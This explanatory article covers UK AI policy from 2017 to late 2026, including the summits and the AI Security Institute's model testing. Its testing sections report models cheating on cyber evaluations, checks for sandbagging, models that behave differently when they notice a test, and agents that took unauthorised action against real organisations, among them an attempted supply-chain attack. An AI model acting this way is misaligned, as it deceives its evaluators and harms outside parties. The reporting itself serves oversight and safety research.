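# United Kingdom AI policy: from the Bletchley summit to the AI Security Institute

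## Background: building a British AI industry, and who in government is in charge

United Kingdom AI policy consists of the plans, spending, institutions and rules British governments have used to deal with artificial intelligence since 2017. Ministers have tried to build a larger domestic industry, win international agreement on the risks of the most capable systems, test those systems, and decide what the law should require of the companies that make them. Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023. By December 2026 it had a respected testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), but Parliament had passed no law giving the institute access to the models it tests.

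Much of this policy concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a chemistry question, whereas a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. A frontier model from 2023 is unremarkable now, so a law or testing programme aimed at the frontier needs regular updating. Few companies build frontier models. Among them, Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and Google DeepMind is based in London but has an American owner.

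Britain's influence on the subject therefore comes more from its researchers and officials than from its own companies. Some of the earliest academic work on catastrophic risk from AI took place at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and the university closed in 2024. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, founded in 2012, still studies AI, engineered pandemics and other threats to human survival.

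Britain's largest contribution to the field itself is DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014 for a reported £400 million. From 2015 the Royal Free London hospital trust, part of the National Health Service, gave the company records of about 1.6 million patients, which it used to test Streams, an app that alerts clinicians to acute kidney injury. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Britain's data protection regulator, ruled that the trust, which was legally responsible for the data, had broken data protection law, partly because it had not properly told patients about this use of their records. The trust was not fined. DeepMind has since developed close ties with the state, and in December 2025 the government and Google DeepMind signed a memorandum of understanding that promised British scientists priority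 access to some of the company's scientific models. In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, questioned Hassabis, now Google DeepMind's chair, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic about the pace of frontier research, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

The same dependence on foreign-owned companies helps explain why governments have hesitated to regulate. A British law on frontier AI would bind companies that ministers want to invest in Britain, and their home government may retaliate. In September 2025 Britain and the United States signed the Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum on AI, quantum technology and nuclear energy, and American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. Washington suspended the deal that December (*US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns*, Washington Examiner,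 2025). Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, found that by late October 2026 the deal had been only partly revived, some investors had left, and the two sides still disagreed over Britain's online safety rules and its Digital Services Tax. The tax takes 2% of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. The United States has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes, and an AI law would apply to several of the same companies.

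### The growth plans, 2017 to 2025

In 2017 Theresa May's government asked Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Jérôme Pesenti, then head of the AI company BenevolentTech, how to expand Britain's AI industry. Their review, published that October, argued that the industry was held back mainly by a shortage of trained people and of data that companies could lawfully use. Its 18 recommendations included an industry-funded master's programme with a first intake of 300 students, at least 200 more doctoral places, and "data trusts", standard arrangements under which organisations could share data safely. Hall and Pesenti also proposed an AI Council to bring industry and government together, and a national role in AI for the Alan Turing Institute, the data science institute in London.

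Ministers responded in April 2018 with the AI Sector Deal, an agreement between government, industry and universities worth up to £950 million. Of that sum, £603 million was newly allocated and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The deal set a goal of 1,000 government-supported doctoral places by 2025 and backed three new bodies: the AI Council, an Office for AI inside government and a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. By early 2024 the government had wound up the council, absorbed the office into a new technology department and renamed the centre.

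The House of Lords had meanwhile set up a select committee, a cross-party group that investigates policy and makes recommendations but cannot make law. Chaired by Lord Clement-Jones, the committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* in April 2018. The peers proposed a voluntary code of five principles, one of which was that AI should never have autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. They also advised that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate", and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own fields. Later governments kept to that advice long after the technology of 2018 had been superseded. A follow-up Lords report of December 2020, *No Room for Complacency*, found coordination across government inadequate and called for a cabinet committee on AI, which would start by drawing up a five-year strategy.

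Boris Johnson's government published a ten-year National AI Strategy in September 2021. Most of it concerned skills, computing, the spread of AI through the economy and a promised white paper on regulation, which appeared in 2023. In one sentence, the government also said it "takes the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes it would bring. Such a system would match people across most intellectual work but pursue goals they did not intend. Few governments had put this concern in a national plan by then. The strategy committed officials only to assessing long-term risks and the state's own technical expertise. The government did not set up a dedicated team to examine frontier models until 2023.

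Keir Starmer's Labour government, elected in July 2024, turned back to growth. It commissioned the AI Opportunities Action Plan from Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped to organise the 2023 summit for the previous government. The plan, published in January 2025, contained 50 recommendations, and Starmer promised to take all of them forward. They included "AI Growth Zones" (areas with quicker planning approval and better power supply for data centres), a National Data Library, and a unit to support British AI companies. Clifford also set a measurable target of expanding the state's computing capacity for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030.

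### Public computing: a promise to check

Training and studying large AI models takes thousands of specialised chips, which few universities can afford. The government therefore funds the AI Research Resource, a group of machines that researchers and small companies can apply to use. When Clifford's target became policy, its largest machine was Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. The Sunak government announced the £225 million machine in 2023, and it opened fully less than two years later, in July 2025, with 5,448 Nvidia chips.

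Edinburgh had a harder time. In October 2023 the Sunak government chose the university to host a national supercomputer for science in general, with installation to begin in 2025. In August 2024 the incoming Labour government cancelled £800 million for it, together with £500 million for the AI Research Resource, on the ground that its predecessors had never funded the promises. The university had already spent £31 million on a building. Ten months later the government reversed itself, and DSIT, in *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer* (2025), announced up to £750 million for Edinburgh. (DSIT was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then led on AI.)

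Construction work began in June 2026, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), published by EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. EPCC's autumn newsletter (2026) reported that the search for a supplier had started only at the end of July. EPCC expected a supplier to be chosen in early 2027 and the machine to enter service in the first quarter of 2028. The extended computer room will have 24 megawatts for the machine, about 14 times the average power consumption of Edinburgh Airport.

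The delay has left a gap between national supercomputers. UK Research and Innovation, the state's main research funder, chose to close ARCHER2, the existing machine at Edinburgh, in November 2026, more than a year before its successor arrives. Mark Parsons, director of EPCC, the centre that ran ARCHER2, called the decision inexplicable. He has an interest in the matter, but the dates support his criticism. Isambard-AI cannot simply take over the work, because scientists wrote much of ARCHER2's software for ordinary processors and have to adapt it before it will run on AI chips. Parsons did see one benefit in the slow start, which has given research groups time to adapt many widely used programs.

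Edinburgh's supercomputer may not count towards the twentyfold target, since DSIT listed it and the expansion of the AI Research Resource as separate investments. A better candidate is a machine that the UK government announced in *A decisive shift to power British AI* in June 2026, with a new £750 million. It will join Isambard-AI, Zenith and Dawn in the AI Research Resource. In *UK pumps money into sovereign AI* (2026), RCR Wireless placed this machine at Edinburgh too, but it may have confused the two projects, which were each allocated £750 million. The new machine is due to be deployed in 2030, the target's final year, so even a short delay could make the government miss the target. Progress is better measured by the capacity researchers can use on a given date than by announced spending.

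### Who decides

Rishi Sunak, prime minister from October 2022 to July 2024, created DSIT in February 2023 to give science and technology their own cabinet minister. In 2024, Starmer moved the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, into the department. DSIT's budget reached £13.9 billion in 2025–26, most of it for research (Times Higher Education, *DSIT’s likely abolition criticised by university and tech leaders*, 2026). Burnham abolished the department as soon as he took office on 20 July 2026.

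*Machinery of Government changes*, a UK government fact sheet from that week, lists AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and AISI as moving to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates government, within a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Other work went elsewhere, and ministers took until September to tell MPs where most of it had gone. The division below follows their letter, which Koopman (2026) described in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*.

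| Responsibility | Holder after the changes |
|---|---|
| Overall AI strategy | AI Taskforce, in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AISI; use of AI in the Civil Service | Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet |
| AI growth, investment and infrastructure; semiconductors, quantum technology and robotics | Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade |
| Cyber security, digital skills and digital government | Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport |
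| AI Economics Institute | Prime minister's office and the Treasury, jointly |

Westminster has devolved health, education and much economic development to Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, so their governments decide how their hospitals and schools use AI. Westminster keeps control of national security and data protection law for the whole UK.

Reporting lines at the centre of government are also complicated. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser, chairs the AI Taskforce and reports to the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) states that the taskforce itself reports to the cabinet secretary (the most senior civil servant) and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The taskforce's remit is to improve public services and economic growth. Narayan attends cabinet and serves in both the prime minister's office and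 the business department.

Critics attacked the change before Burnham had confirmed it. Two industry groups, techUK and Startup Coalition, called it "the wrong change at the wrong time", and a peer told the Lords that 12 months is an eternity in AI, according to City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’*. The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, made the fullest case against it. Dunlop argued in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that such reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds once lost productivity is included, and that DSIT had just got through the disruption of its own creation. The AI minister used to work in one department and now works across two, neither of which runs the Government Digital Service. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, also criticised the change. Her committee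 had found that the digital service's previous move, in 2024, caused operational delays, as Civil Service World reported in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, replied for the government in the Lords that science and technology were not "an isolated issue" and that the new structure would be more coherent and agile. DSIT also had weaknesses. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) quoted the policy researcher Gavin Freeguard on the department's low morale, constant restructuring and slow progress.

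It is harder to settle whether a place at the centre of government helps. Ball credits the Government Digital Service's early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments, but Dunlop recalls that the service struggled to bring about digital transformation from there. The argument for moving AISI is stronger, because its warnings about dangerous models may need a decision from the prime minister, in whose department it now works. The disruption caused by the change is easier to see. In September, more than seven weeks after the abolition, a few policy areas still had not been assigned to a department and some staff did not know where they would work. On 30 November Burnham added a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, almost six years after the Lords had asked for one.

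## Getting governments and companies to agree: Bletchley and the summits that followed

When Burnham announced his cabinet committee, he also announced plans for an international agreement on AI safety, which he hopes to conclude in Manchester in 2027. Britain first tried to broker one in November 2023, when Rishi Sunak's government brought ministers, executives and researchers to Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War.

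### Sunak's case for a summit

Six days before the summit opened, Sunak (2023) said at the Royal Society, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, that only the companies building AI were testing it for safety. He thought they should not be left to assess their own models, because they were competing to build the best models fastest and only governments could properly judge risks to national security. The most extreme danger he named was loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop them. He called this unlikely and told the public not to lose sleep over it. He wanted the state to learn to test models, through a new AI Safety Institute, before it wrote any law.

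Three government papers accompanied the speech, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* (2023). In the main one, the UK government's *Frontier AI*, officials conceded that some experts thought the risks were overstated. They also said that nobody could reliably predict which new abilities a larger model would gain, and that users often discovered abilities that testing before release had missed. The second paper, from the Government Office for Science, set out scenarios for AI up to 2030. The third, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, drew on intelligence assessments and judged that regulation worldwide was incomplete and "highly likely failing to anticipate future developments". Sunak treated the uncertainty as a reason to wait, but it was equally a reason to start drafting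 laws, because they take years to pass and models were improving within months.

### A narrow agenda, a Chinese delegation and no new law

The organisers focused the summit mainly on loss of control and on misuse, such as a terrorist using a model to help plan a biological or cyber attack. In the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), they argued that other bodies, including the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe, were already working on wider harms, and that a two-day meeting had to stay small, at around 100 people. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, from the American think tank CSIS, judged the result a substantive contribution to global AI governance.

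More than 100 organisations objected in an open letter, which Cantwell-Corn (2023) published in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* for Connected by Data, a campaign group that had coordinated the letter with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group. They complained that the summit had pushed aside the workers and communities most affected by AI, while the companies that build frontier systems were helping to shape the rules. As examples of what was already happening, they cited an algorithm dismissing an employee, a lender judging an applicant by postcode, and police using discredited software to predict crime. The signatories included Tabitha Goldstaub, who had chaired the government's AI Council, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms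 for Narrow Focus* reported a separate worry from Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body, who thought "frontier model" was a moving target that would leave existing models outside regulation.

The organisers replied that they did not mean to minimise these harms, but that existing international talks and each country's own policies were better places to deal with them. The point about international talks was reasonable, because the Council of Europe was then negotiating a treaty on AI and human rights. The reply did not address the complaint about who attended the summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that participants raised present harms anyway, and wanted governments to tackle them as urgently as frontier risks.

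The invitation to China divided Sunak's party. The Independent reported that his predecessor, Liz Truss, had asked him to withdraw it, arguing that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person expected it to keep an agreement. Ministers replied in a written parliamentary answer that they could not keep the public safe from AI while excluding one of the leading AI nations. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) advised a delicate approach. China joined the declaration on the first day but not the statement on testing that a smaller group of governments and companies issued on the second. This outcome met much of Truss's objection, because the declaration contained little that a signatory could break. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, written for the Institute for Government, Gill judged that Sunak had withstood the controversy.

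Sunak also chose to ask companies for promises instead of imposing legal duties. He doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for a technology they did not yet fully understand. Promises are also quicker than laws, and the European Union, which had proposed its AI Act in 2021, was still negotiating it when the delegates met. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute rejected Sunak's premise in Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), pointing to a large body of research on how AI works and how to reduce its social and ethical risks. Several delegates at Bletchley suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing, or that developers should have to prove certain models safe before releasing them.

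In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, joined ten countries and the European Union in backing tests of new models before and after release. The commitment was modest, because the text does not oblige a company to hand over a model, set how long testers should have with it, or require anyone to delay a release if the results are bad.

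### What the Bletchley Declaration contains

Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intentional or accidental. The summit's main diplomatic achievement was getting both China and the United States to accept that statement. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop their own policies in response, support an international research network and meet again in 2024.

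Most of these commitments are qualified. Countries will act "as appropriate", and their policies may differ according to national circumstances. The declaration sets no limit on model capabilities, no common test and no penalty, and it creates no body to check compliance. It encourages developers to be open about their safety plans but does not require it. It does not mention military AI, workers, trade unions, or open-weight models, which developers cannot reliably withdraw because anyone can download their trained parameters.

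### Seoul: a promise that outsiders could check

Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in May 2024, where companies made stronger commitments than they had at Bletchley. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at first, and four joined later. The signatories included the leading American developers, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which the company would consider a severe risk intolerable, and explain how it would tell whether a model was approaching them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if safeguards could not keep the risk below a threshold.

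The commitments specified a document to publish and a deadline, so outsiders could see who had complied. In 2025, METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Mistral and Zhipu AI were not among the 12.

Each company sets the thresholds in its own framework and decides whether a model has crossed them. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing detailed safety information about it. Google said it had honoured them. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training more capable models if it could not guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. It argued that stopping alone would achieve little while competitors carried on, and nobody outside the company had the power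 to hold it to the pledge.

Governments at Seoul also agreed to link their national safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 to work on shared testing methods.

### A common account of the science

Sunak had wanted an equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. DSIT commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads a team of independent writers, and about 100 experts contribute in all. AISI provides the secretariat. An advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations comments on the drafts, but Bengio and the writers decide the text. They assess evidence and do not recommend policies.

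By contrast, governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line. Bengio's arrangement is faster and makes it harder for any one government to weaken the findings, but it also gives governments less of a stake in them. The United States backed the first full report, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, in February 2026.

That second edition concluded that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models detect tests more often and may behave differently during them, so a good score can be a poor guide to how a model will act in use. This is awkward for British policy, which has relied on testing since 2023 while ministers put off legislation.

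### Paris, Delhi and a treaty

France gave its summit of February 2025 a broader agenda. About 60 signatories, including China, India and the European Union, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but Britain and the United States refused to sign. British officials complained that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. They denied following the United States, whose vice-president, JD Vance, had attacked excessive regulation at the summit. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, warned that the refusal could undercut Britain's credibility as a leader on safe AI.

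Britain's complaint about national security was fair, because the Paris text barely covered frontier risks. Its complaint about practical clarity was weaker, because the Bletchley Declaration had contained few practical steps either. Britain probably also wanted to stay close to the new Trump administration. Its refusal to sign undermined part of its answer to critics in 2023, when it had said that other forums would deal with the wider harms of AI, because the Paris summit was one that did.

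Britain, the United States and China were among the 88 countries and international organisations that signed the declaration at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The declaration is voluntary and mostly concerns wider access to the benefits of AI. The American delegation was able to endorse it while rejecting global governance of AI at the same summit.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, has produced a stronger agreement, a treaty called the Framework Convention on AI. Britain signed it on the day it opened for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies the convention must ensure that AI used by public authorities, or by companies acting for them, respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It must also provide for risk and impact assessments and give people an effective way to challenge violations of their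 rights. A state may apply the same duties to other private companies or choose different measures to address the risks.

The convention exempts national defence, lets states exclude activities that protect national security, and leaves out most research on systems not yet in use. It therefore addresses the harms in the 2023 open letter better than the dangers on the Bletchley agenda. Signing the convention does not bring its duties into force, and Britain had still not ratified it by early 2026.

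### The Manchester Compact

Burnham wants the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to sign a "Manchester Compact" on AI at its leaders' summit in November 2027, at the end of Britain's year in the chair, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He set out its basis on 30 November 2026, after a letter from AISI had warned him that AI might outrun human oversight. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails:

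- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good ends, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers go beyond the Bletchley Declaration and are the guardrails most likely to meet American resistance. In September, Burnham told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain could act as an "honest broker" between the powers. Hours earlier, Donald Trump had told the same meeting that his government would oppose any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

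The United States had already used its G20 presidency to promote the opposite approach. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports a White House official saying that the US would press members not to create new oversight bodies for AI. On 2 September the G20 issued *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which presents AI as a source of productivity and growth. That week every member, including Britain, backed American-led principles that favour using existing regulators and writing rules for demonstrated rather than hypothetical harms, according to TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). Loss of control on the scale Burnham fears is still hypothetical, so he is asking the G20 to depart from a position that his own government accepted three months ago.

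Burnham could instead have backed a proposal for global rules that Norway and Finland led at the United Nations. More than 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, supported it, but Britain did not. Darren Jones, a former cabinet minister, called these countries Britain's "natural allies" and urged the government to sign, then broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the proposal. Burnham answered that his G20 plan would bring such initiatives together. Staying out makes sense if it helps to win over the United States, where most frontier developers are based, but so far it has not.

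Politico has compared the plan to Gordon Brown's use of the G20 to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report on Politico's analysis. Brown had an advantage that Burnham lacks, because the crash had already hurt the countries Brown needed to persuade, whereas the United States and China each still hope to gain from leading in AI.

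Another statement of principle would add little, since the G20 already has non-binding AI principles, which the Bennett School (2025) traced to the OECD. Seoul offers a better standard because its commitments included things outsiders could count. A substantive compact would state how soon a developer must report a serious incident, and to whom. It would give independent testers a right to examine models, with consequences for companies that refused, and it would define human control precisely enough that a model could be shown not to meet the definition. American and Chinese signatures would matter only on such a text, because both countries have already signed weaker ones.

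The first evidence should come from the proposed international standards, whose details AISI is due to publish before G20 leaders meet in Miami in December 2026. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait until November 2027 to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Yet Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that his government is putting international agreement ahead of a domestic AI law. Stalled G20 negotiations could therefore also delay legislation at home.

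## Testing the most capable models: the AI Security Institute

Most of Britain's influence over the companies that build frontier AI comes from AISI, whose findings ministers use when they argue for international rules.

### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Sunak's government announced £100 million for a team to study the newest AI models, and in June it chose Ian Hogarth as chair. Hogarth, a technology investor, had recently written an essay in the Financial Times urging companies to slow the race towards "God-like AI". When he arrived, the technology department employed one full-time frontier AI researcher. His team became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, around the time of the Bletchley summit.

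By February 2024, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had hired 23 more researchers and begun testing unreleased models, and by May it had a technical team of more than 30, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*. The institute now has over 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Prime Minister's Office announced in November 2026 that the latest Budget had added £500 million to an earlier £200 million, but the money also pays for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The announcement gave no separate figure for AISI, so the institute's current budget is unclear.

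Its leadership has changed more than once. Beaumont, who wrote *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) as director, had joined only a few months earlier. Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to Sunak, was director by September 2026 and now shares the post with Nate Burnikell. Jade Leung, who helped set up the institute, had been both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

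AISI now reports to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, although its website footer still listed it as part of DSIT on 30 November.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

The institute began with a wide remit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* listed risks including cyberattacks, chemical weapons, loss of control, and chatbots that gave biased advice or promoted skewed views. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study criminal misuse of AI.

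The AI Security Institute's remit still included loss of control. In a letter he placed in the libraries of both Houses of Parliament, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this possibility. The institute also kept some of its research on how AI affects society. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published ten months after the change, staff surveyed 2,028 people in Britain and found that a third had used AI for emotional support or company in the previous year.

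Supporters of the narrower remit could point out that a small team has to choose what to work on, and that government can contribute on weapons and cyberattacks because it holds secret intelligence about them. Britain already had regulators for data protection and discrimination. The new name also suited relations with the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias out of the AI Security Institute's work, although biased systems were already affecting people's lives. His objection has force because the regulators left to deal with bias do not get early access to frontier models. If a new model treats job applicants unfairly, regulators will probably find out only after employers have started using it.

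### How a test before release works

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before their developers release them. These pre-deployment tests start with a voluntary agreement. The developer usually gives AISI access to a saved version of the model through an API, which lets testers send it instructions and receive its answers without holding a copy. That version may have different safeguards from the one the public will use. Testers often cannot train the model further, as a determined attacker might, so AISI warns that its scores may understate what a model can do.

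AISI mainly tests models for cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, the ability to work without human direction, behaviour that could contribute to loss of control, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society. The simplest tests are sets of questions. AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions for each of biology and chemistry and gave them to people with doctorates or similar experience. They scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, which is the baseline for the models. Longer tasks ask a model to write laboratory instructions, which other AI models mark from 1 to 10, and AISI has had some of the instructions tried in a real laboratory. In agent tasks, the model gets software tools and has to reach a goal over many steps.

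Staff run many of these tests in Inspect, software that AISI wrote and released free in April 2024. Each test combines a set of tasks, a procedure for giving them to the model (including any tools it may use) and a rule for marking the results. Because the code is public, other laboratories can repeat or adapt a test. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use Inspect.

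A model normally attempts each task ten times. If it succeeds three times, its score for that task is 0.3, and its overall score is the average across tasks. AISI estimates the uncertainty in the overall score by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by the square root of the number of tasks. With 70 tasks and a standard deviation of 0.4, for example, the standard error would be about five percentage points, so a three-point lead would be little evidence that one model is better than another.

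A score can also mislead because the model cheated. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so staff need to read records of what a model did as well as count its successes. They also look for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. An automated search of more than 2,700 past records found no model reasoning openly about sandbagging, though a few noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. The search could have missed a model that hid its reasoning.

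Tests can go wrong in more serious ways. In 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software or suppliers that the target trusts. By October it had tightened the security of its testing systems and acknowledged that more work remained. The institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident, but companies and governments need to know that it can contain the models they lend it.

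The AI Security Institute (AISI) acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that most results go to government and the developers. It keeps the details of its most sensitive tasks secret to avoid helping attackers. A developer can use the results to fix a weakness, delay a release or add restrictions. It can also release the model unchanged, because AISI does not license models and cannot block them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, which is good evidence that developers benefit from taking part.

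### A worked example: open-weight models and cyberattacks

In the summer of 2026, AISI published a comparison of open-weight models with closed ones, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model, defenders with access to the best closed models have limited time to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available to anyone.

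AISI measured that time by looking for the closed model that performed about as well as each new open one, then counting the months between their release dates. For the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, staff used 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. They sorted them by the experience a person would need:

| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks |
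|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Some technical background, little in cyber security | 18 |
| Apprentice | 1–3 years | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 |

Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which is five months older.

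The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. Together these results produced the headline range of four to seven months, compared with six to ten in AISI's internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber abilities of any open-weight model at the time.

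The range simplifies the results behind it. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at cyberattacks, so by that measure V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models. The expert level contained only eight tasks, too few for fine comparisons, and the network had no defenders trying to stop the attack. AISI gave the simulation less weight because it had few such networks, and because a model that stalled might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

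The figure describes how long open models took to match closed models from late 2025 and early 2026, so it also can't be used to predict when they will match today's best closed models. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and open developers might take more or less time to match those. The comparison also covers only cyber skills. It did show that open models can be cheap for an attacker to use. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

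### What two years of testing found

The latest *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. AISI did not name the models, because it wanted to describe the general trend rather than rank companies.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% success, late 2023 | About 50% |
| Software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5%, late 2023 | Over 40% |
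| Simplified steps towards self-replication, such as renting computing power | Under 5%, early 2023 | Over 60% |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below the expert baseline, 2022 | Up to 60% above it |

The biology figure is relative to the experts' score of 38%, so a model 60% above them scored about 61%. A separate comparison came closer to measuring practical help. People without a scientific background had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable laboratory instructions with a frontier model as with the internet alone. The self-replication figure needs more caution, because models did best at the early steps and AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed outside a controlled test. Developers' safeguards are improving but remain uneven, and testers have found ways around them in every system examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute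 gives clearest picture yet*.

Some of these findings soon went out of date. In December 2025 AISI reported that models still struggled with long simulated attacks, but by early May 2026 two models had completed one. The 2025 figures are therefore best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

AISI also studies how well models persuade people. AISI's largest experiment on this, published in *Science* on 4 December 2025, involved nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position, discussed it with a model that was trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that in a control group, and separately checked the accuracy of the models' claims.

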